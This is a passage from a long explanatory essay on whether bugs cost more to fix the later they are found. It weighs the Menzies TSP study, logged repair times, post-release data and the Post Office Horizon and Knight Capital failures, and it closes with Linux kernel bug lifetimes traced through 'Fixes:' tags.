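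In *How Could This Work*, a later chapter of the book, Beck admitted that programmers had tried all his methods before and had mostly given them up as their weaknesses became apparent. He thought they would work now because the cost of change no longer rose exponentially. The practices and the low cost of change therefore depend on each other. A disciplined team can maintain both, but a team that neglects its tests may lose them.

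There was little evidence to test this with. *Empirical Information*, an appendix to Boehm and Turner's book on agile and traditional methods, noted that relatively little agile data was available. *Questioning Extreme Programming* said there was no real data either way on the cost of change in modern software. Jack Ganssle, who writes about software built into devices, called Beck's claim "claptrap" in *Cheap Changes*. He granted that some changes are very cheap, such as reversing the meaning of one input signal in a well-organized program, but he thought decades of research contradicted the general claim. Bossavit later found that same body of research very hard to trace.

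Several supporters of agile methods also don't call the curve flat. James Shore, in a book published by O'Reilly, quotes Beck's premise and then writes that everyone has experienced that the cost of change isn't flat. Scott Ambler argued in Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, that agile teams stay on the low-cost left-hand end of the traditional curve because they find their mistakes soon after making them. The Project Management Institute (PMI) uses Boehm's curve to argue for frequent releases. If Ambler is right, the success of agile teams isn't evidence against a steep curve, because they seldom wait long enough to find out how expensive a late fix would be.

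### Cheaper changes and cheaper diagnosis

Cohn's version of the argument, in Mountain Goat Software's *The Cost of Change Curve Is Outdated*, depends more on tools. He writes that Boehm's curve was accurate when testing was manual and deployment was slow and risky, but that three developments have since flattened it. Modern debuggers let a programmer stop a program and inspect it line by line. Automated tests show within minutes whether a change has broken something important. Building programs from separate components keeps a change from spreading. Cohn thinks AI is now flattening the curve further by reducing the time people spend writing and revising code, so a late change in requirements that once took weeks may take hours or days. He does not think the curve is completely flat, and he says understanding what users need is as hard as ever.

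Cohn gives no measurements, but his account of the tools is hard to dispute. Menzies and colleagues make the same point when they note that Boehm first reported the effect in an era of punched cards. The tools' effect on the ratio between late and early fixes is less clear. If a tool halves the time for every fix, a mistake that took 1 hour to fix early and 40 hours late will take half an hour early and 20 hours late. The firm saves time, but the late fix still takes 40 times as long. Tools flatten the curve only if they shorten late fixes by a larger proportion than early ones.

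Modern tools probably do reduce the work of fixing bugs late in some cases. In the mail-order firm's sales tax example, changes to the code and tests took 44 of the 80 hours of late work. If modern tools cut those 44 hours by three-quarters, the late total falls to 47 hours. The early correction still takes an hour, because it consists of agreeing on a sentence. The ratio of late to early work therefore drops from 80 to 47, which is an improvement, but the curve is still not flat. Most of the remaining work is on the database, old orders, manual and staff training.

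Faster deployment helps even less with the rounding bug, because nearly all the repair effort went into tracing the missing cents. If the firm can now release a corrected line in ten minutes instead of a day, customers get the correction sooner, but someone still has to find the line. A debugger helps a lot once the developer knows which order to examine, but the accountant knew only that the tax collected didn't match the tax owed. Tracing a bug is also harder when the developer has forgotten the code. A host of Ruby Rogues remarked that after two weeks programmers no longer remember writing a piece of code, and Bossavit agreed that this was an excellent reason to expect older bugs to cost more, though not all of them.

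The cost of releasing a fix also varies with the kind of software. Derek Jones, a researcher who collects data on software engineering, wrote in *Another question* that the little evidence he had showed that costs depend on the environment. Where code is cheap to run, faults are generally cheap to fix. Fixes that require access to expensive hardware cost more, and they can become very expensive when a company has to update many devices already in use.

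## Does repair effort rise with delay? The measured data

In the largest study of this question, Menzies and colleagues found no consistent or substantial increase in repair effort from one phase to the next. They examined 47,376 defect logs from 171 commercial software projects between 2006 and 2014 to test what they called the delayed issue effect, the claim that a bug takes much more effort to resolve the longer it stays in the system. A report published two years later, on projects that used the same process, includes records in which fixes during testing took roughly four to ten times as long as fixes during review. The two results probably differ mostly because the researchers calculated the time per bug in different ways.

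### How the projects recorded their time

All 171 projects used the Team Software Process (TSP), a method from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University for planning and tracking work. Two of the study's four authors worked at the SEI, as the paper discloses. Developers timed each task with a stopwatch program that logged the start, end and any interruptions, and a trained coach checked the data before sending it in. Menzies and colleagues believed that developers had recorded more than 90 percent of the time log as they worked, instead of guessing afterward.

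Records like these are much better evidence of effort than dates are. Developers often work on a small task in short bursts over several days, as Jones and Nichols (2021) explain in *The CESAW dataset*, a conversation about a related set of SEI data. One task took 81 minutes one day and 131 minutes the next, but its dates would show only that it had lasted into a second day.

TSP defines a bug as any change needed to make a finished piece of work correct. A typing error counts if a reviewer finds it, but not if the author notices it while still writing. About a quarter of the fixes in the study were to documentation, such as comments and messages.

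For each bug, developers logged the phase in which someone had introduced it, the phase in which they removed it, and the minutes they spent finding and fixing it. Menzies and colleagues decided not to use these minutes, because they leave out meetings and the running of tests. They used this formula instead:

time per bug = working time spent on a removal task ÷ number of bugs found in that task

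A removal task is a review, an inspection or a round of testing. If three people each spend 30 minutes inspecting a design and find nine bugs, the formula divides their 90 minutes by nine to get 10 minutes per bug. Menzies and colleagues acknowledged that the formula can exaggerate the time per bug when tests run slowly and find few bugs.

### What the study found

The table shows the median minutes per bug, with the 90th percentile in parentheses. Nine out of ten bugs took no longer than the figure in parentheses. Blank cells are combinations with fewer than 30 bugs, which the paper does not list.

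| Origin of the bug | Earliest check listed | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 (32), design inspection | 12 (45) | 15 (63) | 11 (46) |
| Planning | 8 (35), requirements review | 24 (53) | | |
| Requirements | 13 (42), requirements review | 10 (40) | 33 (95) | 24 (126) |
| Design | 11 (37), design review | 11 (41) | 17 (75) | 13 (40) |
| Coding | 10 (35), code review | 12 (45) | 14 (58) | 13 (47) |

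Coding bugs took a median of 10 minutes to fix in code review and 13 in system test, a rise of 30 percent. Menzies and colleagues counted a difference as real only if it was statistically significant at the 99 percent level and large enough that a random bug from the slower group would take longer than a random bug from the faster group at least 60 percent of the time. Only planning errors removed in unit test met both conditions, taking 24 minutes compared with 8 in requirements review.

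Menzies and colleagues reported the largest rise in repair effort for errors from before development, which took 2.16 to 4.37 times as much effort to fix by integration testing. The paper's tables give a smaller rise for the same comparison, 1.5 times at the median and about 2 times at the 90th percentile, and the paper doesn't explain the mismatch. Both sets of figures are far below the rises of 37 to 250 times in older charts.

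The results are less flat for requirements mistakes, the main subject of Boehm's curve. Their median repair time rose from 13 minutes in requirements review to 33 in integration test and 24 in system test, and the 90th percentile tripled between review and system test. These differences were not statistically significant. Repair times in system test varied widely, with 108 minutes between the 25th and 75th percentiles, so the study could have missed a real twofold or threefold increase, though it was much less likely to miss a 40-fold one.

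Greg Wilson had taught the curve for more than twenty years, but in a 2021 review of the study by Menzies and colleagues, he accepted that the curve was wrong. He then checked the four undergraduate software engineering textbooks he still owned and found that all of them taught it.

### Limits of the study

Under Menzies and colleagues' strict definition of the delayed issue effect, a late fix takes "very much more" effort only if it takes longer than the fixes in all the earlier phases combined. For coding bugs, the median fix times in the four checks before system test add up to 46 minutes. A median of 40 minutes in system test would therefore not have met the definition, even though it would have been four times the median for code review.

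A cost that doubles with every phase just meets the definition, since each phase costs more than all the earlier ones combined (16 is more than 1 + 2 + 4 + 8). A cost that rises by half with every phase falls short from the third phase on, although after five steps it is 7.6 times the original. Even Boehm's line for smaller projects, which rises to about 5, would fall short if it rose evenly. The statistical tests were more lenient, since any difference that wasn't small counted, and they still showed almost none. The strict definition is therefore more a reason to be careful with the paper's wording than to doubt its result.

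Boehm's line for smaller projects is also the fairer comparison, because the median project in the study had a team of six, lasted 61 days and added or changed about 4,200 lines of code. Boehm would not have predicted a hundredfold rise for projects that small, but the study suggests that even his factor of 5 was too high for them, at least before delivery. For large systems, the best evidence that repair effort rises only slightly with delay is still Royce's missile-defense project, a single case whose individual data points are unavailable.

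Short projects also limit how long a bug can stay hidden. In a 61-day project, a bug could be at most two months old when a tester found it, while the invoicing bug described earlier was 500 days old when the accountant noticed it. By then a developer may have forgotten the code or left the company, and the study's typical project was too short to show how much effort that adds to a repair.

TSP may have kept the effort of late fixes low. Developers checked their own work against a list of their usual mistakes, colleagues then inspected it, and the teams removed 44 percent of their bugs before coding began. Menzies and colleagues argued that TSP mostly monitors work and could not have eliminated such a widespread problem. But they described it as a mature process whose main purpose is to reduce risk, and they did not claim that their findings apply to teams that work in other ways.

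The study did not account for how serious each bug was, and repair effort may rise less with delay for minor bugs. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, for example, late fixes of noncritical defects took only 25 percent longer than early ones. A sample with many typing errors might therefore show little increase even if its few serious bugs became much harder to fix. Menzies and colleagues replied that if bugs that took great effort to fix were common, they would show up at the 90th percentile. That is true, but a project's worst bugs may be rarer than one in ten.

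The data also stop before delivery, while the most famous ratios compare early fixes with fixes made after delivery. Menzies and colleagues answered that the older charts rise steeply well before then. One shows a 40-fold increase by acceptance testing, and another shows a 100-fold increase for large projects before the code is delivered. If those charts described modern projects, much of that rise should have appeared in the study's data. This is a good answer to defenders of the old charts, but it leaves open whether repair effort stays flat during development and jumps at release, when bug reports start to come from users who can't read the code.

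### Minutes logged for each bug

In *Composing Effective Software Security Assurance Workflows* (2018), Nichols, McHale and colleagues used data from 35 TSP projects at three organizations to study tools that scan code for mistakes. William Nichols was also an author of the 2016 study. This time, he and his colleagues reported the minutes developers logged for each bug. The table gives the average minutes per bug at two of the organizations, an avionics company (A) and a business intelligence company (B).

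| Where developers removed the bug | A, coding bugs | A, design bugs | B, coding bugs | B, design bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | | 6.1 | | 5.8 |
| Code review | 4.9 | 14.5 | 4.3 | 11.9 |
| Code inspection | 6.8 | 17.9 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Unit test | 21.4 | 37.2 | 10.9 | 28.4 |
| System test | | | 36.5 | 56.0 |

At company A, coding bugs took more than four times as long to fix in unit test as in code review. At company B, coding bugs took more than eight times as long in system test as in code review, and design bugs took almost ten times as long in system test as in design review. The system test figures are uncertain because they cover only 27 coding bugs and 20 design bugs. The unit test figures are more reliable because they cover 1,179 coding bugs at company A alone.

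These minutes are closer to repair effort than the figures from the 2016 formula. According to Jones and Nichols, the logged time covers finding the bug, fixing it and rerunning the test. The rest of a test phase is roughly the time testing would take if the product had no bugs. The 2016 formula also divides that time, and the time reviewers spend reading correct code, among the bugs.

Adding search time to every bug's repair time can hide a rise in repair effort. Suppose a repair takes 2 minutes in review and 8 minutes in testing, and the search takes another 8 minutes in both. The repair alone takes four times as long in testing, but the total of 16 minutes is only 1.6 times the 10 minutes in review. A similar effect may be present in the 2016 data, where the median for coding bugs in code review was 10 minutes, compared with a median of 1.8 minutes for the times logged in code review at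 company B.

The formula also gives every bug in a task the same repair time, so easy bugs can make hard ones look quicker to fix. In system test, company B removed 298 mistakes in the tests themselves, at an average of 2.5 minutes each, as well as the 20 design bugs that averaged 56 minutes. If a single task had included all of them, the formula would have given each bug about 6 minutes. Real tasks are smaller and less mixed, but they can be distorted in the same way to a lesser degree.

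Another difference is that the 2016 study compared medians, while the 2018 report lists averages, which a few very long repairs can raise. In unit test at company B, the median repair took 5.5 minutes, the average was 18.3 and the longest took 654. The total time a team spends on repairs depends on the average. Nichols evidently thinks late repairs are slower. He told Jones that scanning tools had not slowed initial development, because finding and fixing bugs with them was so much faster than dealing with the same problems in test.

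A higher average repair effort in testing does not prove that waiting made the bugs harder to fix. Reviews may catch the easy bugs and leave the hard ones for the testers. Testers also have to find the cause of a bug. A reviewer who spots the line that drops fractions of a cent has already found it, but a tester sees only a wrong total and would have to trace it even if the developer had written the line an hour earlier.

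The logged times fit this explanation fairly well. Code inspection comes after code review, but the average time to fix a coding bug rose only from 4.9 to 6.8 minutes at company A and from 4.3 to 5.0 at company B. The large jump came when people began running the code. For coding bugs, how they are found may matter more than the delay. Design bugs fit the standard account of spreading mistakes better, because their average fix time roughly doubled between design review and code review, when there was code to change as well. Selection could explain part of that increase, though.

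The Hughes Aircraft tables suggest a rise of similar size, since McConnell read them as showing a factor of 10 for requirements defects. Effort did not rise at every phase, but it could still have risen greatly overall. Repairs took days or fractions of a day, compared with minutes in the TSP data, so the Hughes bugs were evidently much larger.

### One avionics project in detail

In *Time-to-fix when mistake discovered in a later project phase* (2020), a post on his blog Shape of Code, Derek Jones analyzed the project with the most fixes at company A. The project's 38 people logged 7,503 fixes, 72 percent of which took less than 10 minutes. Jones measured the distance between the phase in which a mistake was made and the phase in which it was fixed. Fix times rose with distance, but distance explained just 6 percent of the variation between fixes. Distance and who did the work together explained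 14 percent. The slowest people took about twice as long as the fastest on comparable fixes, and Jones concluded that these personal differences mattered more than the phase.

In 2021 he returned to about 7,000 of the project's bugs in *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* and fitted a simpler rule, in which fix time grows roughly with the square root of the distance:

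fix time ∝ √(number of phases between mistake and fix)

Under this rule, a bug found four phases after the mistake takes twice as long to fix as one found after a single phase, and a bug found after nine phases takes three times as long. Each further phase adds less time than the one before, while on Boehm's chart each phase multiplies the cost.

Jones warned that he had simplified the analysis by choosing which main phase each smaller step belonged to and by treating all neighboring phases as equally far apart. He thought a more sophisticated model might produce a different formula but would probably still show an upward trend. His two posts use different formulas for the same project, so the square root is best taken as describing a gentle slope. The project also built safety-critical software and recorded every mistake, including small ones that other teams would have fixed without recording.

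Average fix times can differ fourfold between phases even when phase and fix time are only weakly related for individual bugs, because fix times vary enormously within each phase. In code inspection at company A, half the fixes took between 1.2 and 8.6 minutes, but the longest took more than 10 hours. The phase is therefore a poor predictor of how long one particular bug will take, but the difference in averages adds up over many bugs. If the 1,179 coding bugs that company A removed in unit test had taken the code-review average, the company would have saved about 320 hours. That is probably an overestimate, since some of those bugs would have been hard to fix at any stage.

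### Bugs fixed after release

Very few records exist of the working time spent on fixes after release. Company B logged only two fixes to released products, which took 100 and 422 minutes. It also fixed ten bugs after development ended but before release, and these averaged 89 minutes. All these times are long compared with the averages for reviews, but a dozen bugs are too few to establish a ratio.

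Larger studies of released software measure calendar time instead. In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) compared 7,128 bugs found after release with the same number found before release in the same open-source GitHub projects. They sorted the bugs automatically, using labels, the wording of each report and who sent it. For example, they counted a report with steps to reproduce the problem as coming from a user of released software, and one that mentioned a failed automated test as coming from before release. When they checked 400 reports by hand, they found 12 in the wrong category.

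| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Median days to close the report, C and C++ | 14 | 25 |
| Median days to close the report, Java | 14 | 28 |
| Median people involved, C and C++ | 2 | 2 |
| Median people involved, Java | 2 | 3 |

Cotroneo and colleagues concluded that in C and C++, bugs found after release are significantly more expensive to fix. The number of days to a fix cannot establish this, because it includes time when nobody is working on the bug. A developer who finds a bug through a failed test may also start fixing it immediately, while a bug reported by an outsider has to wait in a queue. The code changes differed only slightly between bugs found before and after release. The data therefore show that users wait longer for fixes, and are consistent with later-found bugs being somewhat harder to fix.

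Bugs that surfaced after release tended to be in older code, which may make them harder to repair. In a random pair of C or C++ bugs, one found before release and one after, the one found after release would be in the older function about four times out of five. Cotroneo and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lies in reconstructing the context of old code. That would add to the effort of a late repair, but the study did not measure how long anyone spent on it.

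*Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (Pope and Sillito, 2026) covers a different kind of late work, the changes that engineers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, made after outages and other incidents between 2015 and 2025. The median completion time for these changes was more than twice that of other changes, even though the engineers gave them high priority. Pope and Sillito attributed the extra effort partly to the investigation the changes required. But many of the changes were server configuration improvements meant to prevent another incident, so the comparison doesn't show how much effort it takes to repair an old bug.

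### Data that would settle the question

Menzies and colleagues recommended separating bugs that customers report from those found before release, and measuring calendar time and money as well as effort. To measure the effect of delay, researchers would also need to know when the faulty change was made and when someone noticed the bug. Developers would have to log diagnosis, correction and checking separately, because delay could affect each differently. It would also help to know whether the person fixing the bug had written the code.

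Even records this good would not remove the problem that hard bugs tend to be found late, but an experiment could. A company could collect newly discovered bugs that do no serious harm and randomly choose whether to tell a developer about each one immediately or six months later. The developer would get only a description of the symptom, as a user might report it, and would time the repair. Random assignment should make the two groups of bugs about equally difficult at the start.

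If repair times varied as much as those in company B's code inspections, such an experiment would need about 65 bugs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of effort. Detecting a 20 percent increase would take more than 900 in each group.

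## What a hidden bug costs besides its repair

Even if an experiment of this kind showed that delay adds nothing to repair effort, a bug that takes ten minutes to fix could still ruin a company. A simple model separates the costs:

total cost = repair effort + (harm per day × days active) + cost of correcting what the bug has already spoiled

A bug is active on the days it produces wrong results, up to the day of the fix. The rounding bug on the mail-order firm's invoices was active for the last 312 of its 512 days.

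### One week or two years

Suppose the same firm's program leaves the $5 postage charge off every order from abroad. Ten such orders come in each day, and the firm can't ask customers for the money later, so it loses $50 a day. Each order also leaves a wrong figure in the accounts, which costs $2 in bookkeeper's time to correct. Fixing the bug takes a developer ten minutes and costs $10.

| | Found and fixed after one week | Found and fixed after two years |
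|---|---|---|
| Repair | $10 | $10 |
| Lost postage | $350 | $36,500 |
| Correcting the accounts | $140 | $14,600 |
| Total | $500 | $51,110 |

The repair is the same, but the bug costs about 100 times as much if the firm finds it after two years instead of a week, because two years is 104 times as long. If the firm found the bug after one day, the total would be $80, and finding it after two years would cost more than 600 times as much. The ratio therefore depends heavily on the two dates compared.

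The cost of correcting the accounts may not grow as evenly as it does in the table. A developer might write a short script that corrects 7,300 entries as easily as 70, which would eliminate most of the $14,600. But a wrong figure can spread through a firm's records much as a wrong requirement spreads through a project. After two years, the firm has probably used the wrong figures in tax returns and sales forecasts, which someone would have to redo.

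### Accounting bugs in the Post Office's Horizon system

Britain's Post Office began introducing Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in late 1999. It handled about 6 million transactions a day. Subpostmasters, who ran branches under contract, used it for their accounts, and the Post Office prosecuted many of them over money that Horizon wrongly showed as missing.

In December 2019, the High Court ruled on a case that 555 claimants had brought against the Post Office. In *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the judge, Fraser (2019), went through 29 entries in a table of bugs that the two sides' experts had drawn up. One of them, the Suspense Account bug, affected the account where a branch holds unexplained differences until someone settles them. After a July 2011 change to how Horizon archived old data, the system failed to delete some records from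 late 2010. When the same accounting period came around a year later, Horizon used the old records as if they were current, and the affected branches began their next period with a wrong balance.

Fujitsu eventually identified 14 affected branches. One had a loss of £9,799.88 and another a gain of £3,100, while some discrepancies were £161 or less. The two branches with the largest discrepancies had told the Post Office about them in 2011–12. The Post Office wrote off the amounts but did not ask Fujitsu to investigate, and the error returned the following year. This time a branch's report reached Fujitsu on February 25, 2013, and Fujitsu found the cause within three days. The corrected code reached all branches eight months later.

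The archiving change was almost 20 months old by then, so its age evidently did not make the bug hard to diagnose. But the delay allowed a second round of wrong balances. If the Post Office had passed on the first reports, even a repair that took eight months would probably have prevented that second round. The model fits this bug less well because the bug did its harm once a year rather than a little every day. For bugs like this, the number of times the bug is triggered is a better measure than the number of days.

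The Dalmellington bug stayed hidden for much longer. It affected cash transfers to part-time branches in places such as village halls. After Horizon logged a user out automatically, a screen for recording a cash delivery could stay open, and each press of "enter" recorded the delivery again. In October 2015, a subpostmaster tried to transfer £8,000, and the system recorded £32,000. Fujitsu then searched its records and found 112 possible cases since February 2010. Neither company had recognized the bug in those five years, because the result looked exactly like a user mistakenly recording the same cash twice.

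Yet Fraser found that the Dalmellington bug left no subpostmaster with a shortfall in the end. The Post Office or the subpostmasters had corrected 108 of the 112 cases at the time, without knowing that a software bug was the cause. The main burden in the accounts was therefore having to make the same correction repeatedly. Routinely comparing records and correcting differences can keep harm from building up, even when nobody knows the cause.

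A bug that lasts longer doesn't necessarily reach more people. The Receipts and Payments Mismatch bug affected about 60 branches in 2010, mostly between August and October. The Suspense Account bug affected a quarter as many, in two rounds a year apart.

A bug can also keep doing harm after someone notices it. The Callendar Square bug could duplicate a transfer of cash within a branch. In February 2006, a Fujitsu employee wrote that the underlying problem had been "around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks." Fraser dated its effects from 2000 to 2010, although the Post Office maintained that they ended in 2006. As far as he could tell, nobody had told subpostmasters about the problem, so those whose accounts didn't balance had no reason to suspect it.

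### How much of the Horizon scandal was due to delay

*Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reported that redress payments to victims had passed £1.7 billion by October 2026. This total covers the whole scandal, and nobody can divide it among individual bugs. Much of it also reflects how the Post Office used Horizon's figures. A public inquiry found that the organization's leaders should have known Horizon was faulty, but they "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" when they prosecuted subpostmasters (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*).

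The average payment was also much larger for people with convictions. The government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) lists £319 million under the scheme for this group, where 540 people had accepted at least an interim payment, or about £590,000 each. The main scheme for shortfalls had paid £1,026 million and settled 12,260 claims, or roughly £84,000 per claim. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but a conviction does much more damage than a wrong balance, and a bug can lead to a conviction only if people trust the software's output.

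Delay still mattered, because the Post Office could keep treating shortfalls as theft or carelessness for as long as the bugs remained unexplained. But the Dalmellington bug was active in the same system for five years without leaving subpostmasters with a loss, so delay alone does not explain a bill of this size.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US stocks. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold as many shares as the customer wanted. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight moved this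 counter to another part of the router in 2005 and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send orders without limit if activated.

Nothing triggered the bug for seven years. In July 2012, Knight wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, or on-off setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

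On the morning of August 1, seven servers handled customers' orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

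Knight had a chance to find the problem that morning. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled," but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but this made things worse by starting Power Peg on those servers too.

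Finding the flaw in 2006 instead of on July 31, 2012, would have saved Knight almost nothing, because on either date someone could have deleted the code, which the firm no longer used. Finding it on August 1 cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The seven years in which the code was inactive did not directly add to the loss, and an alarm that stopped the router after one minute would probably have prevented most of it.

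### Harm that accumulates and bugs that wait

Delay raises the cost of a bug when each day adds new harm, as with the missing postage charge, or when other records build on the wrong output. The Suspense Account bug had the second effect on a small scale, since a leftover figure became the opening balance for the next period. An inactive bug has neither effect, so waiting adds little to what it has cost so far.

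A bug that has not yet been triggered can still be a risk. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being triggered on any given day, the chance that this happens within two years is about 7 percent. If the resulting failure would cost $1 million, a company that knew about the bug should be willing to pay up to about $70,000 to remove it at the start of those two years, even though it will most likely cause no trouble in that time. In hindsight, the delay will seem to have cost either nothing or $1 million.

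In practice the risk is rarely the same every day. Power Peg became dangerous because Knight changed the code around it, and the rounding bug became active because the mail-order firm changed its prices. An inactive bug may be fairly safe for years in a system that nobody touches, but daily changes give it many more chances to become active. The number of changes is probably a better guide to this risk than the bug's age.

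### Why these cases give no average

Horizon and Knight Capital are well documented because they were disasters. Courts and regulators have no reason to investigate a bug that cost $80, so published cases will greatly overstate what a typical hidden bug costs.

A random sample would avoid this bias but would need to be enormous. Suppose a million other bugs had cost $100 each. Adding Knight's loss would raise the average from $100 to about $560, while the median would stay at $100. With ten million other bugs, the average would be $146. The average depends heavily on one event and on the number of ordinary bugs, which nobody knows.

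Researchers would also struggle to agree on what to record for each case. Knight's loss could be blamed on a seven-year-old bug, if the cause was moving the counter in 2005, or on a mistake less than a week old, if the cause was the missed server. Those two entries would support opposite conclusions about whether delay raises costs. For Horizon, even the number of bugs is uncertain. After studying its records for the trial, the two experts could say only that strong evidence linked between 12 and 29 distinct bugs to lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. Fraser (2019), in *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects*, gives the periods in which the bugs had effects, which range from one month to about ten years, but these don't always show when someone first recognized the bug.

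### Whether this rescues the steep curve

Harm to users makes many late bugs far more expensive, as the former ICL engineer argued, but it isn't evidence for Boehm's curve, which describes the cost of correction. Knight's $460 million loss, for example, doesn't show that Power Peg was hard to correct. Measured repair times also leave out users' losses, so they don't show that late bugs are cheap for the people affected.

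The original data may mix the two kinds of cost, since some of Boehm's sources may have counted total expense instead of working time. If that expense included harm done in operation, the harm might explain part of the steep rise in cost after delivery, but the surviving records are too poor to check this.

Total cost also follows a different pattern from Boehm's chart. A bug does no harm to customers until someone uses the software for real work, however many project phases the bug has passed through. Once the bug becomes active, its cost rises at a rate that depends on what the software does and how many people rely on it. A mistake from the last day of coding can be as harmful as one from the requirements phase, and a small program that sends payments may need more protection than a large one that displays recipes.

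The curve mainly supports spending on careful requirements and design work. Harm in operation is also a reason to spend on limiting how much damage a program can do before someone looks at it. The SEC criticized Knight for having no adequate control that compared the orders leaving its router with those that had entered, and no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. Either could have limited the loss even if nobody knew Power Peg was there. At the Post Office, investigating the first reports of wrong balances would have done more good than reviewing the specification again.

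A manager can estimate some of these costs without relying on studies from the 1970s. The mail-order firm knows how many orders it receives from abroad and what it charges for postage, so it can work out that a missing charge would cost $50 a day. The firm would find it much harder to estimate how many days would pass before someone noticed, because its records contain only the bugs already found.

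## Measuring how long bugs hide: the Linux kernel record

The Linux kernel has probably the best public record of how long bugs last. Its developers have used the version-control program Git since April 2005, so every change they have accepted since then has an author and a date. When they fix a bug, they usually name the earlier change that caused it. Jenny Guanni Qu used these notes in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (2026) to calculate that kernel bugs last 2.1 years on average, although half last about eight months or less. Both figures cover only bugs that somebody found, fixed and traced to their origin.

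### The "Fixes:" tag

The developer who fixes a bug adds a line to the description of the commit. The line starts with "Fixes:", followed by the first 12 characters of the identifier of the commit that introduced the bug, and then that commit's title. A fix from August 2025, for example, points to this commit:

`Fixes: d205dc40798d ("[NETFILTER]: ctnetlink: fix deadlock in table dumping")`

A researcher calculates the bug's lifetime by subtracting the date of the earlier commit from the date of the later one. Commit d205dc40798d dates from August 2006, so this bug lasted 19 years.

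Developers wrote such notes only occasionally, and in various forms, until October 2013, when the kernel community began to settle on this format. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* only 152 properly tagged fixes from 2013, but 11,000 to 13,000 a year since 2019. They also checked a random sample of 383 tags by hand, and about 81 percent clearly pointed to the cause of the bug. In most other cases, they couldn't tell whether the tag did so, or the tag named either a commit that had only added the function where the bug later appeared or an earlier fix that hadn't fully worked.

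### What Qu found

Qu published her analysis on the website of Pebblebed, an investment firm, but her count is consistent with the academic data. Lyu and colleagues collected 76,046 tagged fixes up to November 2022, and Qu found 119,449 up to January 2026. That is an increase of about 14,000 fixes a year, close to the rate Lyu and colleagues reported. Qu's dataset has 125,183 records because some fixes name more than one earlier commit.

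She had started with about 10,000 recent fixes, and the results changed when she added the rest.

| | Fixes from 2025 | All fixes since 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 9,876 | 125,183 |
| Mean lifetime | 2.8 years | 2.1 years |
| Median lifetime | 1.0 year | 0.7 years |
| Lasted over 5 years | 19.4% | 13.5% |
| Lasted over 10 years | 6.6% | 4.2% |

Qu attributed the difference to a backlog of very old bugs that developers are only now finding. The length of the record probably also contributes, because the Git history begins in 2005 and a bug fixed in 2015 can't have a recorded lifetime of more than ten years. The 2025 figures are therefore a better guide to the age of the bugs developers are fixing now.

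The oldest bug in the data, in a tool for configuring network cards, lasted 20.7 years, which is as long as the record allows. It may well be older, because the record starts in April 2005, when Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, moved the existing code into Git in a single commit without its earlier history. Bugs already in that code appear to date from then, even if they were written in the 1990s. By September 2025, developers had traced 657 fixes to that commit.

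Lifetimes also differ by type of bug.

| Type | What goes wrong | Mean (years) | Median (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race condition | The result depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Integer overflow | A number becomes too large for the space reserved for it | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Use after free | The kernel uses memory it has already given up | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Memory leak | The kernel never gives up memory it no longer needs | 3.1 | 1.4 |
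| Null dereference | The kernel follows an address that points nowhere | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Deadlock | Two tasks wait for each other forever | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Race conditions can last so long because they cause trouble only when the timing is exactly wrong. A deadlock also depends on timing, but people notice it because it makes the system hang. Qu's program sorted the bugs by keywords in the commit descriptions. *Who Writes the Bugs?*, Qu's second post about the same data, reports that the program couldn't classify about 68,000 of them, so the table covers a minority of kernel bugs.

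Bugs in drivers for the CAN bus, a network used in cars and industrial machines, had the longest mean lifetime of any kernel subsystem, at 4.2 years. Bugs in the networking protocol SCTP followed at 4.0 years. The mean was 1.4 years for graphics and 1.1 for BPF, which runs small user-supplied programs inside the kernel. Qu suggested that few people test CAN and SCTP, while graphics and BPF have their own fuzzing systems.

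The age of the code may explain part of this difference. Intel's newest graphics driver entered the kernel in early 2024, and by September 2025 developers had traced 159 fixes to the commit that added it. None of those bugs could have lasted two years, however well anyone tested the driver.

### The netfilter leak

The 19-year-old bug was in netfilter, the part of the kernel that filters network traffic. Netfilter keeps a table of connections and counts how many parts of the kernel are using each entry. The kernel can delete an entry only when its count reaches zero. If a program requests the whole table, netfilter sends it in pieces. Each time a piece fills up, netfilter adds one to the count of the entry it has reached, which keeps that entry in place until the next piece. Later it subtracts one.

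In August 2006, Patrick McHardy changed this code to fix a deadlock. Afterward, netfilter could stop at the same entry twice in a row, add two to the count and subtract only one. The count then never returned to zero, so the kernel never deleted the entry. On a computer that runs programs in containers (isolated environments), shutting down a container could hang forever while the kernel waited for the count to reach zero.

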